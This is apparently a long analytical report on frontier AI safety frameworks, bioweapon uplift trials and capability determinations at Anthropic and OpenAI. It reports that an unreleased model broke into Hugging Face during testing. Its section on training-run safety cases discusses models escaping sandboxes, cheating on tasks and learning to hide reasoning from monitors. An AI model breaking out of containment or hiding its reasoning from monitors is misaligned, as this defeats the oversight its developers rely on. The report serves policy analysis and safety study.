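The first premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. It holds for misuse when equally capable models are sold elsewhere. But a company's models can also sabotage its research, and thieves can steal their weights. A pause removes these risks, and competitors do not automatically replace them. The first premise is also hard to reconcile with the third. A leading developer's models are at least as capable as anyone else's, so it cannot easily claim that it adds little to the risk.

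The strength of the second premise depends on how long the pause lasts, how close the competitors are, and how careful the next developer in line is. If a developer with similar safeguards takes over, the world loses little. Anthropic's policy said that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and version 3.4 still says so. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies, both slowed down without waiting for everyone else. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive setback and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. A frontier developer can therefore tolerate a short delay. The premise is more plausible for a pause of a year or more, which is how long it might take to build security that can withstand attacks by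 states.

Anthropic has decent evidence for the third premise. It says its old policy led it to develop better filters for weapons-related content, encouraged rivals to adopt similar frameworks and helped inform the laws that now require them. But Anthropic also admits that government action on AI safety has been slow and that federal policy has shifted towards competitiveness. After more than two years near the frontier of AI development, it had still not obtained the binding rules it considers necessary.

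A more general problem is that every developer can argue this way. Each can regard itself as the careful one and expect the others to continue. If all of them reason like this, they all continue, and each one's expectation proves correct. A developer that just wants to lead can use the same argument as one whose leadership really makes the world safer.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises show that a promise to pause needs an exception for reckless competitors, which version 2.2 had. To justify dropping the promise, Anthropic also has to show that keeping it with that exception did harm.

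### Karnofsky's and GovAI's replies

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, thinks the change allows the company to describe its risks more honestly. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years, while it built security that no company can yet provide. He felt that staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that the models hadn't crossed those thresholds, though he doesn't believe they made unreasonable calls.

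Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would alarm anyone into action. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. A company that paused during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some of its competitors would welcome the opportunity. He accepts that pausing alone may someday be right, but he isn't confident that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance.

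This argument is better than the one from competition because it explains why the old exception wasn't enough. Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, the old promise was worth little, but readers also have less reason to trust the duties to delay that remain in the appendix.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but later changed their minds. They see three options for a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep the promise and pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or, as they prefer, it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

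Williams and Freund still have substantial worries. Breaking a promise to pause by releasing a dangerous model would damage a company's reputation more than publishing a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release anyway. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. Williams and Freund suggest some modest promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Neither would make Anthropic lose its lead, so the argument about competition is no reason to refuse them.

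### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an external review.

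Changes to the policy itself need less agreement. The chief executive and the officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can in principle change a rule and act on the change the same day. Under version 2.2, it had to publish changes before they took effect. Karnofsky argues that changes are hard in practice, and it took him about a year to get the current revision through.

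OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, has the final say on releases and on changes to the framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

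Google names three internal councils that may approve a response plan, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. It lists them with "and/or", so it is unclear which of them must agree.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it did so because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold and because an unreleased model had, during testing, broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

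Safety cases like the one Google requires usually concern a system's deployment, and safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI's guidelines for training, published on 28 September as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, applied the idea to an earlier stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

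The guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises them, have three main parts:

- Alignment: developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and should track whether models notice that they are being tested. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model might then learn to hide it from monitors.
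- Containment: developers should attack their own sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with partly trained models, to find the holes first.
- Monitoring: a live system should catch harmful actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

A safety case has to combine evidence about the model and its safeguards into one argument. Suppose a model tries to escape in 1 of every 1,000 training episodes, the sandbox fails to stop 1 attempt in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 10. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens about once in 10 million episodes, which may or may not be rare enough for a very large run. But a model that can escape the sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitor, so multiplying the numbers could badly underestimate the risk. Much of a real safety case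 would involve showing that the safeguards don't fail together.

The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The advisory group "may" review these decisions. These practices are stricter than the 2025 framework in some ways, but until OpenAI puts them into a framework, it can change them without amending its policy.

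It isn't clear how much of this the law would enforce. The risk processes in OpenAI's compliance document apply mainly to models it has deployed externally. They cover internal models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the compliance document.

### What the companies want the law to require

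If no developer can safely make binding commitments alone, the obvious remedy is a law that applies to all of them. Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's own reasoning implied that it should have been lobbying harder for this.

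In October 2026, Anthropic asked for courts to have the power to suspend AI systems, in a draft federal bill and a letter to California. OpenAI, in its own letter, asked for mandatory shutdown mechanisms. A court order takes the decision to stop a system away from the developer, while a shutdown mechanism only makes stopping possible, so its value depends on who may use it and when.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported that OpenAI had already asked for international standards in September, partly to solve collective action problems. OpenAI also wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement of AI until it can be done safely. Around the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate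 each time a model was about to pass a set level. Society could raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grew.

OpenAI's proposal came a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward legislation on the pace of development. InfoCom reports that OpenAI didn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't check them.

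## Trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

The safety frameworks put biology first on the assumption that would-be attackers mostly lack expertise and that a model could supply it. Researchers can test part of this assumption by giving people a model and measuring how much further they get than they would without it.

### How a trial measures uplift

In a typical trial, researchers randomly choose which participants may use an AI model, which makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled. The others get only the internet because, as Anthropic argues, a model's usefulness should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative. Both groups attempt the same task. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so the task is either harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills or a written plan that experts grade.

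Trials usually express uplift as a ratio. If 20 people in 100 succeed with a model and 10 in 100 succeed without one, the ratio is 2. Some researchers instead compare odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds here are 20/80 and 10/90, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The two measures nearly agree when success is rare but can differ widely when it is common. Researchers also give an interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

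The first trials tested people on written tasks. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom had a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. With the model, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND had a few dozen people plan a biological attack with or without a model, and also found no significant difference. Its participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

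### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The other 76 had only the internet. The trial measured what the models could do without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous content in the public versions.

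The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but had to work out the methods themselves. Assessors judged each sample without knowing which group it came from. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

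Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, so people with models succeeded about a fifth less often. One more success in the model group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18. The interval around the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

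Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, or about 31 people against 14. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), surveyed separately, expected 27% and 12%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial had little chance of detecting a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been about 75%.

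The trial shows that the forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, a result as low as 4 in 77 would have been extremely unlikely. But the ratio they forecast, 2.25 (27% with models against 12% without), still lies inside the interval. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that novices rarely finish this work than that models don't help them.

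The separate tasks are more informative, because more people completed some of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the success rates:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
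| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The widest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 53 people succeeded with models and 42 without. The gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues checked several tasks in two sets of participants, so they had several chances of finding such a gap by luck. Still, the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked within the tasks, and it finished the cell task about six days sooner.

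After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is probably the best single figure for mid-2025 models, but the analysis was designed to extract information from a trial with too few successes, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

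Modest gains on individual tasks could also compound. If an attacker had to complete three independent tasks, and a model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). Real tasks aren't independent, since someone who is good at one is often good at the next. For the three core tasks in this trial, the pooled estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

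### Trials on paper and on screen

Models help people much more with written tasks. In trials in 2025, Anthropic asked participants to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, who had up to two days. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made "substantially fewer critical failures". In groups this small, one or two talented people can shift the average a lot. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial at the six other developers it examined in July 2025.

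A better plan may still not work. Anthropic said in March 2025 that even the best plan from an earlier trial contained mistakes that would make it fail in practice.

Anthropic also ran written trials with experts. In one from late 2025, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included two trials, one on a virology protocol (the written steps of an experiment) and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the card, reports that the virology protocols of people who used Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Two summaries of the card give different average scores for the internet-only group, 0.27 and 0.37 out of 1, but both put people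 with Mythos Preview at 0.64 or more. None of the plans was fully workable.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the largest computer-based study of novices. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with models and working without them. Another 47, with scientific training and some programming experience, did longer tasks either with models or without them. Participants used mid-2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

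Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four sets of questions, and on three of them novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The result is less impressive because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Many novices evidently failed to get the model's best answer, or to recognise it.

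Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar advantage in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute didn't say how many people took part or how many in each group succeeded. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as making success "almost five times more likely", but 4.7 times the odds can mean a smaller increase in the probability of success. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, for instance, 54% of the group with models would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

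Transformer also quotes the institute as saying that its internal studies showed novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model. This may conflict with the Active Site trial, or the tasks may have been easier than the trial's. The institute hasn't published the figures needed to tell which.

None of these results shows that people could carry out what they wrote. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded that developers' biology tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and that settling the question would probably require physical trials. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautionary safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

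### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

One explanation for the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and struggle to put into words. A novice may read a correct instruction and still handle the cells badly. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that starting a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Textbooks also cannot fully teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time.

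Hong and colleagues found that participants with and without access to AI models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants had to pick the right components before doing any practical work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 completed the task, which made practical skill look like the obstacle.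 But many of the 56 had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

Much of the failure thus came at the planning stage, before laboratory skill mattered, and the models' advice was often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that models would quickly produce answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is probably too high, because the people who identified the right components were likely to be more careful in the laboratory as well. Even with a correct plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle.

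Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but nobody has yet measured how much those models help novices in a laboratory.

Users may also get better at working with the models. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem from a photograph of their cells. But people who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive, so more practice may not help much unless it teaches people to ask better questions.

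METR (2026) published lessons from Luca Righetti, one of its researchers and another senior author of the trial. He thinks the trial justified somewhat lower estimates of the current risk, and says several people did lower theirs. He isn't sure, though, whether such trials understate or overstate how much models help outside the laboratory. They could understate it because novices may learn slowly and other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But the trial also made the work easier in important ways, since some tasks were simplified and participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project.

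Developers release new models so often that such evidence is hard to keep current. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. This would work for a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards later, but a warning after release would come too late for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

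### Why a doubling can matter a little or a lot

An uplift ratio alone doesn't show how dangerous a model is. The expected number of deaths a year is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the deaths from a success. The following figures are invented:

| Attackers | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
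| Novices, if the work is nearly impossible for them | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Novices, if the work is merely very hard | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Well-funded expert teams | 0.1 (one every ten years) | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

If a model doubles the chance of success, it adds 1 expected death a year in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A trial could measure the same ratio in both cases. For the expert teams, a model that raised the chance of success by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, would also add 1,000 expected deaths a year, and no trial of realistic size could detect an improvement that small.

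The laboratory trial measured only part of the middle factor, since it left out obstacles such as getting materials and releasing the agent. Anthropic argues that materials are becoming less of an obstacle as supplies and standard equipment get cheaper. RAND (2026) thinks that cutting off key materials and information may still stop a lone person with few resources, and the nine overlapping defences it recommends against AI-enabled biological attacks include wider screening of products and customers. The Active Site trial provides no evidence on how much of an obstacle materials are, since it gave participants everything they needed.

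Trials can't measure how many people would try to make a biological weapon, because the researchers assign the task to every participant. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and that those who do rarely have the skills. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if average people with murderous intentions can get those skills from AI, one of them will eventually use them. Both could be right, because even very few willing attackers could be dangerous if each had a fair chance of success. RAND adds that AI lowers motivational barriers as well as technical ones, in which case a model could increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. That seems plausible, but it would be very hard to test.

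Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have so far had a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk. Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report of a New York Times analysis, says he expects that models designed specifically for biological research could change this. Trials in which novices use general chatbots provide little evidence about such models.

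### Help for experts and states

The biggest gap in this evidence concerns well-resourced teams. They already have laboratories and trained staff, so a lack of hands-on skill may barely limit them, but they may still want help with a new design or a problem outside their specialities. Anthropic's written trials with biologists are relevant here, but no published trial has measured how much models help experts with laboratory work.

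In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that they included "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic also says that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An attempt to get help shows intent, but it doesn't show how much the help would have achieved.

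A trial with experts would be much harder to run. METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight. Expert teams also vary more in skill than novices do, so researchers would need many teams to separate the model's effect from the team's skill. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, urged the company to run more evaluations with human participants. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so its assessments now depend on how much the models help experts.

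## How developers test their models against danger thresholds

Developers decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold mostly from tests they can run in days or weeks, because a laboratory trial with human participants can take a year and a developer may release several models in that time. This decision is called a determination. If the developer finds that the model has reached the threshold, the safeguards that the framework sets for that threshold take effect.

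### How OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's September 2026 determination on GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because it ended in a positive finding and OpenAI published much of the evidence. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. Hardened systems have extra defences.

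On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, then spent the next three and a half weeks gathering more evidence.

Some of that evidence came from automated tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has five attempts at each flaw and earns partial credit for progress, or full marks if any attempt ends in a complete attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. A model can get a perfect score even if some of its attempts fail, because it needs only one success in five for each flaw.

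OpenAI also suspected that contamination, meaning exposure to test material during training, had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's article on the launch, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%.

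The drop from 100% to 39% may not show heavy contamination, because the two figures probably measure different things. OpenAI describes the fresh results as rates of complete attacks, which suggests no partial credit. And 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, so the figure must be an average over repeated attempts, not a count of flaws that Astra exploited at least once. Comparing the models is more informative. Astra scored about a quarter higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the public benchmark, where noze gives Sol 78.5%, but succeeded more than three times as often on the fresh set. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

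OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened. They supervised it for safety and checked its results but weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. It could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

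Irregular, a security company, tested the model separately and found a similar improvement but a different limit. Its main test, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

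This makes it debatable whether Astra meets the threshold as written. The first condition, which OpenAI paraphrases in its plain-language summary of the finding, requires success against many hardened critical systems. OpenAI's experts demonstrated success against two hardened systems, and Irregular's results suggest that the best-defended targets were still out of reach. The second condition fits the evidence better, since the experts gave Astra little more than a goal and it did the remaining work itself. Neither condition specifies how hardened a target must be or how many count as "many". OpenAI took the cautious option and treated the threshold as met, against its commercial interest in a quick release.

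Before release, OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards that included details too sensitive to publish. The Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI announced the Critical finding on 1 September and released the model and its system card two days later. (Google also released its Gemini 4 Argon model with a safety report that Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, called robust.) OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system because some copies may still be vulnerable. Withholding them is sensible, but it means that outsiders can't repeat the expert assessments, which were probably the most important evidence.

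### Precautions and positive findings

Most decisions about whether a model has reached a threshold have been less definite. The main ones since May 2025 are of three kinds: the developer took precautions because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold, found that the model had reached one, or decided that it had not.

| Date | Model | Determination | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
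| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections activated | Precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Precaution |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower of two thresholds for automated research | Not reached |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2, novel weapons | Not reached |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Precaution |
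| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Positive finding |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Not reached |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Positive finding |

The November finding comes from the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI called Astra the first model it had released externally at that level, and again rated it Critical in cybersecurity.

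Both kinds of positive finding concern work that testers can watch a model do. They can see whether an attack on a browser succeeds. To test self-improvement, OpenAI can give a model real problems from its own laboratory, such as 41 bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of them, a result OpenAI still placed below its High threshold. In biology, testers can't ask a model to complete the dangerous task, so developers have to infer the danger from questions about laboratory work.

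OpenAI used four such tests for the High threshold, which concerns help for novices. It took its pass marks from the performance of human experts:

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

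The result on tacit knowledge depends on how OpenAI scores questions the model refuses. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which is below the threshold. OpenAI assumes it could have answered the 16 it refused, which raises the total to 54, above the threshold. Excluding those questions would also have put the score above the threshold, at 38 out of 44, or 86%. The model fell short only on published protocols, which is a little odd, since those are the ones it is most likely to have read.

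Based on these scores, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High "precautionarily", and added that further laboratory trials might change this decision. The card's summary leaves out this qualification and says Astra reaches the High level. Anyone who reads only the summary would take the biology and cyber findings to be equally firm.

A precautionary rating is a reasonable response to this kind of evidence, because a developer that waited for proof would leave its model without strong safeguards in the meantime. But once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to pay for the slow, expensive trial that would settle the question. OpenAI first took this precaution in biology in July 2025, and its biology rating was still precautionary 14 months later.

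For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI gave Astra four tests in which it had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Three were new and used unpublished data. Astra fell short on all four, coming closest on the older test, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says they were difficult to set and calls them preliminary, so "not Critical" here means that Astra scored below thresholds that OpenAI set recently and expects to change.

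### Anthropic's new wording for novel weapons

Developers can also change the threshold. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

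The old wording stands in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and the new wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| | Before 26 May 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help from the model | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who gets the help | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
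| Work covered | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process, from design to dissemination |
| Size of the harm | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording requires a model to help its users much more, enough to stand in for a world-leading specialist, but it also covers less destructive weapons. A model that fully replaced such a specialist in work on a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the new wording but not the old wording.

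Mythos 5 seems to have met part of the old threshold's wording. "Significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean nearly the same thing. Anthropic's statement refers to well-resourced actors and the old threshold to moderately resourced ones, but the old threshold gave such teams only as an example. It's unclear whether the potential harm was large enough, because the old threshold concerned weapons far worse than COVID-19 and Anthropic's statement didn't say how destructive the weapons might be. The statement therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold, though it would have been much harder to explain why the model hadn't.

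Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a good case for the revision, because almost any capable model helps experts significantly with something, if only by reading papers faster, and a threshold that every new model crosses can't distinguish the dangerous ones. A shortage of expertise is a more specific bottleneck, and testers can at least try to check whether a model removes it.

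The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic was about to publish its assessment of a model that the old wording might have covered. The company also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself. It had changed this threshold before. In March 2025 it introduced one for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", which the 2026 text changed to expert-backed teams. Three wordings in 14 months make it hard to tell whether successive models are getting closer to the threshold.

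Anthropic had less to gain from the change than it may appear. Under the 2026 policy, if a model crosses CB-2, the company only has to extend its existing protections and advise policymakers, not stop. Declaring the threshold crossed would mainly have hurt Anthropic's reputation, and perhaps its case for releasing the model.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in the same year. Both revisions changed only one of the two ways to meet it, which is to accelerate AI progress dramatically. The other way, replacing the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, stayed the same.

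The original text of February 2026 referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI's capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, Anthropic settled on the first meaning. Its website said that this didn't significantly change the substance, while the policy's own changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes". In July it changed the test again:

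| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
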